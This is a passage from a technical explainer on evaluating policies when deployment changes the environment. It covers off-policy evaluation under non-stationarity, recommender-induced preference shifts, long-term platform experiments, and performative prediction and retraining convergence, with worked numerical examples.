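Step 3 needs care because the regression predicts one noisy estimate from another. Noise in the predicted estimate averages out over many days, but noise in the predictor does not. Suppose the target policy's true value is 10 on one day and 9.5 on the next, and the estimate for the first day is equally likely to be 0 or 20. The regression then fits a line through the origin to two clusters of points at (0, 9.5) and (20, 9.5). Its slope is 0.475 instead of 0.95, and a larger log would not correct the error.

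In general, independent noise multiplies the estimated slope by the average squared true value divided by the sum of that average and the noise variance. Chandak and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the errors on the two sides of the regression are uncorrelated. In the robot's log, w_i appears on both sides, so the errors are correlated and the bias is milder. Ordinary regression would give a factor of 0.931 instead of 0.955, which implies wear of 6.9% a day instead of 4.5%.

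To remove the bias, OPEN uses an instrumental variable, a third quantity that is related to the true value on day i but not to the error in its estimate. The estimate for day i − 1 meets both requirements, since performance usually changes gradually while the day's random error is new. OPEN first predicts e_i from e_(i−1), which filters out most of the noise, and then uses the prediction in the main regression. In the simplest version, the two stages reduce to a single ratio:

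factor = sum of [ e_(i−1) × w_i × e_(i+1) ] / sum of [ e_(i−1) × e_i ]

Ordinary regression would have the sum of e_i squared in the denominator, and squared errors can't cancel because they are never negative. Here each estimate is multiplied by one from a different day, so the errors cancel on average.

A few pairs of consecutive running days can still dominate the result, because each pair has a combined weight of 81. OPEN's final version applies the weights to the regression's squared errors and rescales the weights to lie between 0 and 1. Chandak and colleagues prove that, when the relationships are linear, the estimated factor converges to the true one as the log grows.

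### What has to stay fixed

OPEN replaces the stationarity assumption with a weaker one, that the environment may change but the way it changes must stay the same. If a day of running reduces the robot's earning power by 5% during the log, it must also do so after the switch. Past performance must also contain enough information to predict the next change. If performance rises and falls in a cycle, a single past value isn't enough, because the same value occurs on the way up and on the way down. Using several past values solves this problem.

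More history does not help if the damage is hidden. Chandak and colleagues give the example of an industrial motor that degrades without any effect on its output until it breaks, so the log would show steady performance up to the day of the failure. The assumption would also fail if motors overheated after several days of continuous running. The logging policy runs a motor five days in a row in only one of every 100,000 five-day stretches, so its log would contain almost no examples of this overheating.

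Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated settings, including the robot. In another, a car's engine lost power depending on how fast the car had been driven. The third simulated a diabetes patient whose body switched between two conditions regardless of treatment, so the change was passive. In the fourth, four air ambulances served 34 zones of a conflict region. The number of urgent calls rose and fell for outside reasons, while the ambulances became slower with use, so the change was hybrid.

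In each setting, the algorithm received 2,000 logged episodes and forecast the target policy's performance over the next 200. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each speed of change. They calculated the true performance by copying the simulated environment and averaging 30 possible futures under the target policy. Standard importance weighting worked best when nothing changed, but its error grew as the environment changed faster. When the environment did change, Prognosticator, an earlier method that extends past trends and allows only for passive change, did better, and OPEN did better still. OPEN also beat Prognosticator on the diabetes task, where the double correction was unnecessary.

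These results show that the correction works when change follows a regular pattern. They provide little evidence of how often real environments follow one, because the researchers programmed the wear themselves. OPEN's estimates also became erratic in some of the fastest-changing cases, and the algorithm gives no confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues say it would be "irresponsible" to use the algorithm as it stands where safety is critical.

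### Seasons and weekdays

More recent work has improved forecasts for the passive case. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, start from the fact that a log contains no data from the future but often contains days that resemble it. To estimate how a new recommender would do next Saturday, for example, a music service can use the Saturdays in its log. Their estimator gives each Saturday record an extra weight of 7, because Saturdays make up a seventh of the log, and gives records from other days a weight of zero. It then applies the usual importance weights for the actions.

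Next Saturday may still differ from past Saturdays, for example because listening grows towards Christmas. A regression model has to predict this difference, and any error in that prediction biases the estimate. The service could reduce the bias by using only Saturdays in December, but it would have fewer records and so a noisier estimate. Shimizu and colleagues' procedure chooses how to group dates by estimating both the bias and the noise from the log.

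They tested the approach on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. They trained new recommendation policies on data from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and evaluated them on data from the following month. The outcome was the time a user spent on a video divided by the video's length. Policies trained with the new method scored 1.67 on average, compared with 1.48 for the best of the older methods and 1.39 for Prognosticator. The scores varied a lot between the ten training runs, with standard deviations from 0.31 to 0.70, so the 0.19 gap between the new method and the best older one could be due to chance. The scores are also themselves off-policy estimates, since nobody deployed the new policies.

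The method covers gradual and sudden changes, provided they recur with the calendar or the regression model can predict them. In its formulas, the outcome depends on the context, the action and the date, but not on what the policy did earlier. It would therefore not account for the robot's faster wear, because every Saturday in the log was recorded on a robot that had mostly walked during the week. Shimizu and colleagues object that OPEN, like Prognosticator, has to estimate past performance for each period and then extrapolate from those noisy estimates. That criticism is fair, but their own method does not correct for changes the policy causes.

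### When recommendations change tastes

A policy can change people's tastes, which also determine how they judge the policy. Suppose a viewer would rate nature films 6 out of 10 and celebrity gossip 5. If a recommender showed her gossip every day for a year, she might come to rate gossip 8 and nature films 4. Her average rating would rise from 6 to 8, but by her original tastes it would fall from 6 to 5. A log from the earlier period would give gossip a value of 5, so the deployment shift would be +3 by her new tastes and zero by her original ones.

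*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting how a new recommender would change users' tastes before a platform deploys it. The researchers train a neural network on the platform's records of which items each user saw and which one the user chose. The network learns to infer a user's current tastes and predict the next choice. To simulate a new recommender's effects, it predicts the user's choice from the items that recommender would show, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process. The method requires an assumption about how tastes turn into choices, since nobody observes tastes directly.

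Carroll and colleagues also score each recommendation by the tastes the user had at the start, and by the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. A recommender that does well only by the tastes it has created will score badly on both measures.

They tested this on simulated users, whose true tastes the researchers knew. The log had 10,000 users' histories of ten choices each. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, which made them easier to please. One recommender was myopic, meaning that it tried only to satisfy the user's tastes at that moment. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole period. A third did the same but also received credit for pleasing users by their initial tastes and by those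 they would have had with random recommendations. The table gives total engagement per user when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of how tastes changed:

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with credit for other tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

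The long-term recommender scored higher on the usual measure because it moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The myopic recommender also moved them in that direction, though less far, so a recommender can change tastes without planning ahead.

A real platform would have to rely on the network trained on its records. When Carroll and colleagues did so, the network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated how well the long-term one performed. It estimated that recommender's score by initial tastes at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A platform that used such estimates to decide whether a recommender was acceptable could therefore approve one it should reject.

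Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that would reward changing users' tastes, so their experiment does not show that real recommenders change tastes this much. They say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. A log from a single recommender might also be a poor source for the forecast, because the network would have to predict how users respond to sequences of items that no user had seen.

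### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment in which one week of different recommendations led to a lasting change. A large short-video platform wanted its users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The platform did this for a randomly chosen group of users, so the researchers could compare them with a control group.

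During the campaign week, late-night use in the treated group was 14.75% higher than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's learning. Before the campaign, it had seldom shown celebrity videos to some users who would have liked them, so it had little evidence of their interest. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender kept showing these users related videos. In this account, the environment changed because the recommender learned, while users' tastes stayed the same.

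Higher use alone cannot establish this, because people who had developed a taste for celebrity videos during the week would also have kept watching. The researchers therefore examined what the recommender showed people afterwards and how the effect varied with their earlier exposure to such videos. They conclude that the pattern is consistent with the recommender revealing demand that already existed.

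Because assignment was random, this is strong evidence that a temporary policy had lasting effects on that platform. It is weaker evidence about why, and it does not show that recommenders change people's tastes. Under either explanation, the result is a problem for an analyst working from old records. A log from before the campaign would have come from a recommender that had not yet learned about these users, and reweighting the log's records would not have revealed what the recommender would learn.

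### Changes slower than the test

Even a live experiment can easily miss slow effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between three days and three months. The experts reported that a change to how social media content is ranked takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users.

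If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, the part visible after t days is:

share visible = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

On the seventh day the effect is 15% of its full size, after two weeks it is 28%, and after three months it is 88%. A one-week test could easily miss the effect, because 15% of a small change is often less than the random variation in the data.

The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign if a gain appears before a larger loss. Suppose more sensational content immediately raises use by 1% but also gradually drives people away, causing a loss that approaches 3% with the same 30-day half-life. After two weeks, the net effect is a gain of about 0.2%. It turns negative on the eighteenth day and approaches −2%.

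A longer log does not solve the problem if the platform assigns policies visit by visit, as in the Bing experiment, because everyone's habits then adapt to roughly the same mixture of old and new recommendations. To measure the slow effect, the platform has to keep some users on the new policy throughout.

Sigerson and colleagues collected several cases in which platforms did this for long enough to see the effect change:

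| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent higher after a year |
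| Pandora, a music service, changed how many advertisements it played | Effect measured at two months | Up to more than twice as large after a year |

The experts thought that the published literature exaggerates how common such reversals are. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision based on two weeks of data would have matched the decision based on two months of data 95% of the time. Microsoft reported that it found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. A short test of an ordinary product change therefore usually gets the sign of the effect right. But a comparison that ends after two months cannot reveal a reversal like Facebook's, where activity was higher at one month but lower at two years.

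A short test that finds no effect is also hard to interpret, because a benefit may appear only after the test ends. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a one-month trial on a platform for short-term jobs. A new algorithm directed more recommendations to active job listings, but it did not detectably increase the number of positions filled on them. The paper argues that the benefit will come later, after workers have added these listings to their favourites and returned to them. Its simulation predicts sizeable gains, but it is unclear when they would appear, because the number of weeks that one simulated round represents is unknown.

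Platforms that cannot wait to measure long-run effects often try to predict them from ordinary records, for example by comparing users who happened to hear more advertisements with users who heard fewer. Pandora's experiment lasted 21 months, so researchers could check such predictions against the measured effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that the predictions were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when the methods controlled for many differences between users.

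The workshop considered one change at a time and did not cover the combined effect of many. A platform might make 50 changes in a year and test each for two weeks. If each change slowly reduced use by 0.1%, no single test would be likely to detect it, but the changes together would reduce use by about 5%.

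## Performative prediction and what retraining can achieve

Platforms that change their products many times a year also retrain their models on newer data. Each new log reflects the previous model's effects, so a company might hope that retraining will correct every deployment shift soon after it appears. Research on performative prediction studies when repeated retraining converges and how good the final model is. Retraining converges if the data change only slightly and smoothly as the model changes. The final model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, but a different model might do much better once deployed.

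### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance, such as "I apologize", carries out an action. A performative prediction likewise affects the outcome it predicts.

Economists discussed the problem long before computer scientists did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce reliable economic forecasts, because people would act on a forecast that had enough authority and their actions would change the outcome. He thought this distinguished all forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones.

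In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when she seems sure to win, so a forecast of x% gives her 70 − x/4 percent of the vote. She gets 55% if the pollster publishes 60%, and 56.25% if he publishes 55%, but if he publishes 56%, the forecast comes true.

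Such a forecast exists whenever the result varies continuously with the forecast. The result is at least 0% when the forecast is 0% and at most 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. If the result jumps, there may be no such point. For example, if the candidate gets 45% after any forecast above 50% and 55% after any other, no published forecast is correct.

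To find the right number, the pollster still has to know how voters respond. Machine learning is even harder, because a model makes a separate prediction for each person and is usually too simple to predict everyone correctly.

### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the modern field. It describes a model by its parameters, θ, and introduces the distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on data that results from deploying φ. This corresponds to V(new, old), except that lower is better.

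A model's performative risk is Risk(θ, D(θ)), its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. This corresponds to V(new, new). There are two ways for a model to be "best":

- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

The first definition compares all models on the data that θ produced, while the second compares each model on the data it would produce itself.

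The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to a change of model:

distance between D(θ) and D(φ) ≤ ε × distance between θ and φ

The distance between the distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is zero, the model has no effect on the data. Strategic classification is a special case in which D describes how applicants respond, as in the example of the lender with a public cutoff.

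### Two kinds of video

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same numbers can describe a platform that predicts whether visitors will watch a video. Without a model, they watch 70% of the music videos and 30% of the lectures they come across. The model predicts 0.5 + θ for music and 0.5 − θ for lectures. The platform gives more space to videos with higher predictions, so raising a prediction by one percentage point raises actual viewing by 0.2 points:

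- chance that a visitor watches a music video = 0.7 + 0.2θ
- chance that a visitor watches a lecture = 0.3 − 0.2θ

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the visitor watches and 0 if not. The average loss of model θ on data produced by model φ is then:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = 0.25 − 2θ × (0.2 + 0.2φ) + θ²

This is lowest at θ = 0.2 + 0.2φ. The original log was collected before any model was deployed, so φ = 0 and ordinary learning gives θ = 0.2. As the platform deploys each new model and retrains, θ rises to 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25, the stable model.

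Setting φ equal to θ before minimising gives the optimal model. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.333.

| Model | Loss on the original log | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2, from ordinary learning | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| θ = 0.25, stable | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| θ = 0.333, optimal | 0.228 | 0.183 |

Evaluating the three models on the logged data ranks them in exactly the wrong order. Even with unlimited data from before deployment, an analyst would confidently reject the optimal model.

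The stable model predicts that visitors will watch 75% of music videos, and they do. The optimal model predicts 83%, but they watch only 77%. The optimal model still has a lower loss because its exaggerated predictions push viewing further from 50%, which makes each visitor's choice easier to predict. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, the platform gains more by steering visitors than it loses by learning less accurately.

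If the platform started with the optimal model, θ = 0.333, retraining would replace it with a worse one. On the data that the optimal model produces, a model with θ = 0.267 has a loss of 0.179 instead of 0.183, so it looks like an improvement. Once deployed, however, it has a loss of 0.186. Further retraining would bring the platform back to θ = 0.25.

The effect has the opposite sign when predictions undermine themselves, as when an app predicts that a road will be fast and drivers crowd onto it. If the response is −0.2 instead of 0.2, retraining overshoots, going from 0.2 to 0.16 to 0.168, and settles at 0.167. The optimum is 0.143, which is lower than the stable value.

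### Why retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss satisfies two conditions and the data are not too sensitive. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit by which θ increases. It must also be smooth, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β. Retraining then converges if:

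ε < γ/β

The proof compares what happens after deploying two different models, θ and φ, that are a distance s apart.

Step 1: By the definition of sensitivity, the two sets of data are at most ε × s apart.

Step 2: The loss is smooth, so its average slope at any given model differs by at most β × ε × s between the two sets.

Step 3: Retraining on the data from φ gives the model at which the average slope on those data is zero. At that model, the average slope on the data from θ is at most β × ε × s.

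Step 4: Let r be the distance between the two retrained models. By strong convexity, the slope must be at least γ × r at a distance r from the model that is best for the data from θ. So γ × r ≤ β × ε × s, which gives:

r ≤ (εβ/γ) × s

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two different models closer together. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so setting φ to the stable model shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

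In the video example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the factor is 0.2. This matches the distances from 0.25, which are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Three rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction could take 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years for a company that retrains monthly.

The theorem assumes that the company sees the whole distribution after each deployment. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for limited samples, but the number of records it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later results for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each record and converges under nearly the same conditions. Collecting more records between deployments reduces the number of deployments needed but increases the total amount of data needed. *Tight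 Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports that retraining can converge faster if it also uses data from earlier deployments.

### When the conditions fail

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. For example, the data can be too sensitive to the predictions when a bank charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, because the extra interest makes default more likely. Suppose 4% would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk. If the bank repeatedly retrains on the latest default rate, it predicts 4%, 6%, 7% and 7.5%, and eventually settles at 8%. If each point added 1.1 points instead, the predictions would be 4%, 8.4%, 13.2% and 18.6%, and they would keep rising. With squared error, γ/β is 1, so the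 sensitivity condition holds for a response of 0.5 but not for 1.1.

Strong convexity matters even if the response is tiny. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be y × θ, and suppose that deploying θ makes y equal to 0.01 × θ. If the company starts at θ = 0.1, y is slightly positive, so the best model on those data is −1. Deploying −1 makes y slightly negative, so the best model becomes 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Because the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

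A loss that is not smooth can cause the same switching. Suppose the loss is (θ + 1)² when y is positive and (θ − 1)² when y is negative. The loss is curved, but its lowest point jumps from θ = −1 to θ = 1 when y goes from positive to negative.

Companies can often choose a loss that meets these two conditions, for example by adding a penalty on large parameters. They have less control over how people respond, and the response may jump when a decision depends on a cutoff. Suppose a school gives extra help only to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%, and pupils graduate only if they get that help. If the model predicts 100% for everybody, nobody gets help and nobody graduates. Retraining changes the prediction to 0%, so everybody gets help and graduates. The next model predicts 100% again, and retraining never settles because no single prediction is stable.

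Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite research on Wisconsin public schools, where graduation rates jump at the cutoff for extra support. They also point out that many doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold.

### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data depend only weakly on the model. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart. In the video example, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is only 0.083, so the bound holds but is not very informative here, since it covers 40% of θ's range.

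If visitors respond more strongly to predictions, retraining can converge to the worst model available. Suppose visitors have no initial preference between music and lectures, but each percentage point added to a prediction raises actual viewing by 0.8 points. Let θ range from −0.5 to 0.5, so predictions can range from 0% to 100%. The performative risk is then 0.25 − 0.6θ². It is highest at θ = 0, where retraining converges and the model predicts 50% for every video.

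If the platform starts by predicting 100% for music and 0% for lectures, visitors watch 90% of the music videos and 10% of the lectures, and the loss is 0.10. The best model for those data has θ = 0.4 and would reduce the loss to 0.09, but its loss after deployment is 0.154. The next round gives θ = 0.32 and a loss of 0.189. With further retraining, θ gradually approaches 0 and the loss approaches 0.25. Each new model has a lower loss than the last on the available data but a higher loss once deployed. Retraining still converges, as the theorem guarantees, because the sensitivity of 0.8 is below the limit of 1.

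The platform could easily check that θ = 0 is stable. It would collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data and get the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because it means comparing the model with every alternative, each evaluated on the data it would produce.

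The optimal model may also be a bad policy, because the loss may not measure what people care about. If the school predicts 50% for all its pupils, nobody gets help, nobody graduates and the squared error is 0.25. If it predicts 49%, everyone gets help and graduates, but the error is 0.26. The most accurate model is therefore one under which no pupil graduates. The school could avoid this by defining its loss as the share of pupils who do not graduate. A video platform that minimises prediction error has a similar problem, because making visitors more predictable does not necessarily make them happier with what they watch.

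### Randomising between models

When ε is greater than γ/β, a stable model may exist but be very hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding one is PPAD-hard. Computing Nash equilibria is in the same class of problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method. They avoid this difficulty by letting the company randomise between several models. A mixture of models is stable if its average loss on the data it produces is no higher than that of any single model on the same data.

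They obtain such a mixture from a no-regret algorithm, which chooses a new model in each round. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds T, approaches zero as T grows. Many standard methods have this property, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes. The company runs the algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each new decision.

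The proof starts from the mixture's expected loss, which is the average of the expected losses of the T models, each on its own data. The algorithm chooses each model before it sees that round's data, so the difference between observed and expected losses averages out to zero. On the observed data, the algorithm's average loss exceeds that of the best single model by regret/T. The mixture is therefore stable to within regret/T.

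The argument works for any distribution map, because no-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model. The data distribution can therefore respond strongly to changes in the model, and it can jump at a cutoff.

The school's predictions converge to 50% if it retrains on all past years instead of only the latest one. Each new prediction is then the average of past outcomes, so starting from 100%, the predictions are 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%. The school helps every second group of pupils. Its average squared error approaches 0.25, whereas retraining on only the latest year gives an error of 1 every time. Half the pupils still do not graduate, because stability concerns only the accuracy of the predictions.

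The approach also works when several companies influence the same data, as competing navigation apps do. Under an earlier theorem that Farina and Perdomo cite, retraining by all the companies converges if the sum of their squared εβ/γ ratios is below 1. If each company has a ratio of 0.4, at most six companies can meet this condition. This limit does not apply to mixtures, provided every company uses a no-regret algorithm.

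The main limitation is the number of deployments required. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, regret/T shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold requires about 100 times as many deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but be able to change its model only a few dozen times a year.

In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments needed. Their algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out some of the possible models, then deploys one of those that remain. For a model with d parameters, the number of deployments is roughly proportional to d × log(1/gap). Reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 50% more deployments instead of 100 times as many. They also prove that, for very small gaps, no algorithm can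 do much better on every distribution map.

This makes stable mixtures practical for models with few parameters. A model with a million parameters could still need millions of deployments in the worst case, unless the company knew something about how people respond.

Farina and Perdomo also show that if the loss is strongly convex and smooth, and ε is no greater than γ/β, the company can average the parameters of the models in the mixture and deploy the result as one stable model. Averaging requires a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture, which their algorithm produces. The result holds even when ε equals γ/β, a case the original convergence theorem does not cover.

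Mixtures let a company reach stability in more cases, but they do not bring it closer to the optimum. Farina and Perdomo cite cases where stable solutions have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open what would make stable solutions optimal as well.

### Policies that change rewards and transitions

The models so far make predictions about separate cases. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies that act repeatedly in the same environment. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and moves the environment to a new state with some probability. In the paper's version, the rewards and the probabilities both depend on the deployed policy. An autonomous car, for example, may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave around it.

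Their simplest example has one state and two actions. Suppose a radio station plays new songs a share θ of the time and old hits the rest of the time. Playing more new songs makes listeners want hits more and new songs less, so the average reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a new song and 0.5 + 0.2θ for a hit. If the station plays only hits, it earns 0.5 per song, and a new song would earn the same, so the station has no reason to change and the policy is stable.

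The best policy is to play new songs a quarter of the time. New songs then earn 0.45 and hits 0.55, for an average of 0.525. But playing only hits would look better, because importance weighting on a log from this station would value that policy at 0.55. If the station switched, it would earn 0.5, a deployment shift of −0.05. Further retraining would not bring the new songs back, because they would not look better than hits.

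Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the station, or any other learner, adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The required penalty can be very large. Suppose there are 10 states and two actions, and each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before (a discount factor of 0.9). If the rewards have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the transitions a sensitivity of 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight above 265,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 660,000 under any policy. The learner would therefore spread its actions as evenly as possible and almost ignore the rewards. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

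Every round of retraining also involves off-policy evaluation, because the learner sees the changed environment only through the policy it has just deployed. Mandal and colleagues therefore need an overlap assumption when data are limited. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to a standard model of problems with very many states, but its method still finds a stable policy rather than an optimal one.

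Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm deploys the policy with a small random change, then with the opposite change, and compares the results. Each version earns rewards in the environment it creates, so the comparison includes the deployment shift.

If the radio station currently plays 10% new songs, it could try 11% and 9%. It would earn 0.5172 per song at 11% and 0.5148 at 9%. The difference of 0.0024 over two percentage points is a slope of 0.12, so the station should play more new songs. The slope falls to zero at 25%, the optimum. A real policy has many settings, so the algorithm averages the results over many random directions before each step.

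Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired, but the number of test deployments grows with roughly the fourth power of the accuracy, so getting ten times closer could take 10,000 times as many. The guarantee also requires a bonus for random behaviour, and this bonus must be large compared with the environment's response. The algorithm therefore finds the best policy for a goal that includes the bonus. In a simulation, it did better than retraining, even when measured by the reward without the bonus.

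### Populations with memory

An obvious objection to the framework is that it assumes the distribution map D(θ) is the same whether the company deploys θ as its first model or after years of using others. In practice, motor wear persists after the model changes, and people need time to learn about a new rule.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the map with a transition rule. The new distribution depends on the deployed model and on the previous distribution:

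new data = Tr(previous data; θ)

In one of their examples, the population moves only part of the way towards its full response in each round. Suppose visitors to the video platform from the first example close half of the remaining gap each round. If the platform starts with the original log and retrains after every round, its models are 0.2, 0.22, 0.232 and 0.239, instead of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. They still approach 0.25, but more slowly. A test after one round would also detect only half of the first model's effect on viewing.

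Brown and colleagues call a model and a distribution a stable pair if the distribution stays the same while the company keeps using the model, and the model is the best one for that distribution. They prove that retraining converges to such a pair under conditions like those of the original theorem, but with a stricter limit on the sensitivity ε. When γ and β are equal, ε has to be below 1/2 instead of below 1.

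Another of their examples shows why. A model predicts a single number, and the next outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction). Retraining sets the prediction equal to the latest outcome. With ε = 0.4, the predictions settle at 5. With ε = 0.6, they keep growing, from 1 to 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on, although they would settle if the next outcome didn't depend on the previous one.

In the second case, raising the prediction by 1 raises the next outcome by 0.6. But if the company keeps the higher prediction in place, each outcome raises the one after it, and the total increase approaches 1.5. A company that measured only the first response would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

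A company can also wait before retraining. If three groups of customers respond to a new model after zero, one and two rounds, the company can keep each model for three rounds so that every group has responded. Brown and colleagues find that waiting takes about as many rounds in total as retraining every round, with less retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) applies a similar idea to policies, deploying the same one several times before retraining. Waiting would not help in the example with ε = 0.6, because the long-run response of 1.5 is too strong.

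Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to populations with any kind of memory. They call a sequence of models stable if its long-run average loss is no higher than that of any single model on the same data. The result requires no assumption about how people respond, but it compares the sequence with single models only on the data that the sequence produced.

This can guarantee little, as the example of the robot with the worn motors shows. If the robot runs every day, it has no regret by this standard, because walking would have earned less on each day, given the state of the motors. But it would have earned more over 20 days by always walking.

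## Why the shift grows with capability and reach

The theorems about retraining take the strength of the world's response as given. The size of a deployment shift depends on four things: how far the policy's actions depart from the logged ones, how strongly the world responds to each decision, how many cases the policy decides, and how similarly its copies act. A more capable policy causes a larger shift only if it increases at least one of these, which it often but not always does.

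### The side road at different levels of reach

In the route example, the side road takes 10 + 20x minutes when a share x of all drivers use it. The log comes from a morning when x was 0.1, so side-road trips took 12 minutes. Suppose the service has since lost some customers to rivals, which send all their customers down the main road. The service now sends all its remaining customers down the side road, so x equals its reach, the share of all drivers it directs.

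| Reach | Estimate from the log (minutes) | Actual journey (minutes) | Deployment shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 11 | −1 |
| 10% | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 22 | +10 |
| 100% | 12 | 30 | +18 |

The estimate is the same in every row because the importance weights don't depend on reach. At 10% reach it is correct, since the new policy puts as many drivers on the side road as the old one did. At 5% the road is emptier than it was in the log, so the estimate is slightly too high.

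Now suppose the service sends only a share s of its customers down the side road, and write r for its reach. Then x = r × s, and the average shift over all its customers is:

shift = s × 20 × (r × s − 0.1)

The 20 is the strength of the response. The old policy had s = 0.1, so a higher s means a larger departure from the log. With full reach, the shift is 4 minutes at s = 0.5 and 18 minutes at s = 1. Doubling s more than quadruples the shift, because more customers use the side road and each of their trips takes longer.

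Reach matters so much here because the drivers share a road. In the coupon example, each customer who pretends to hesitate responds only to her own chance of a coupon. A larger shop would lose more in total, but the average shift per customer would be the same with 100 customers as with a million.

### Copies that act alike

Suppose the service directs every driver again, and each driver's phone picks the side road with probability one half. If each phone draws its own random number, about half the drivers take each road and the average journey lasts 25 minutes. If all the phones use the same random number, everyone takes the side road on half the mornings and the main road on the others, and the journey lasts 30 minutes either way.

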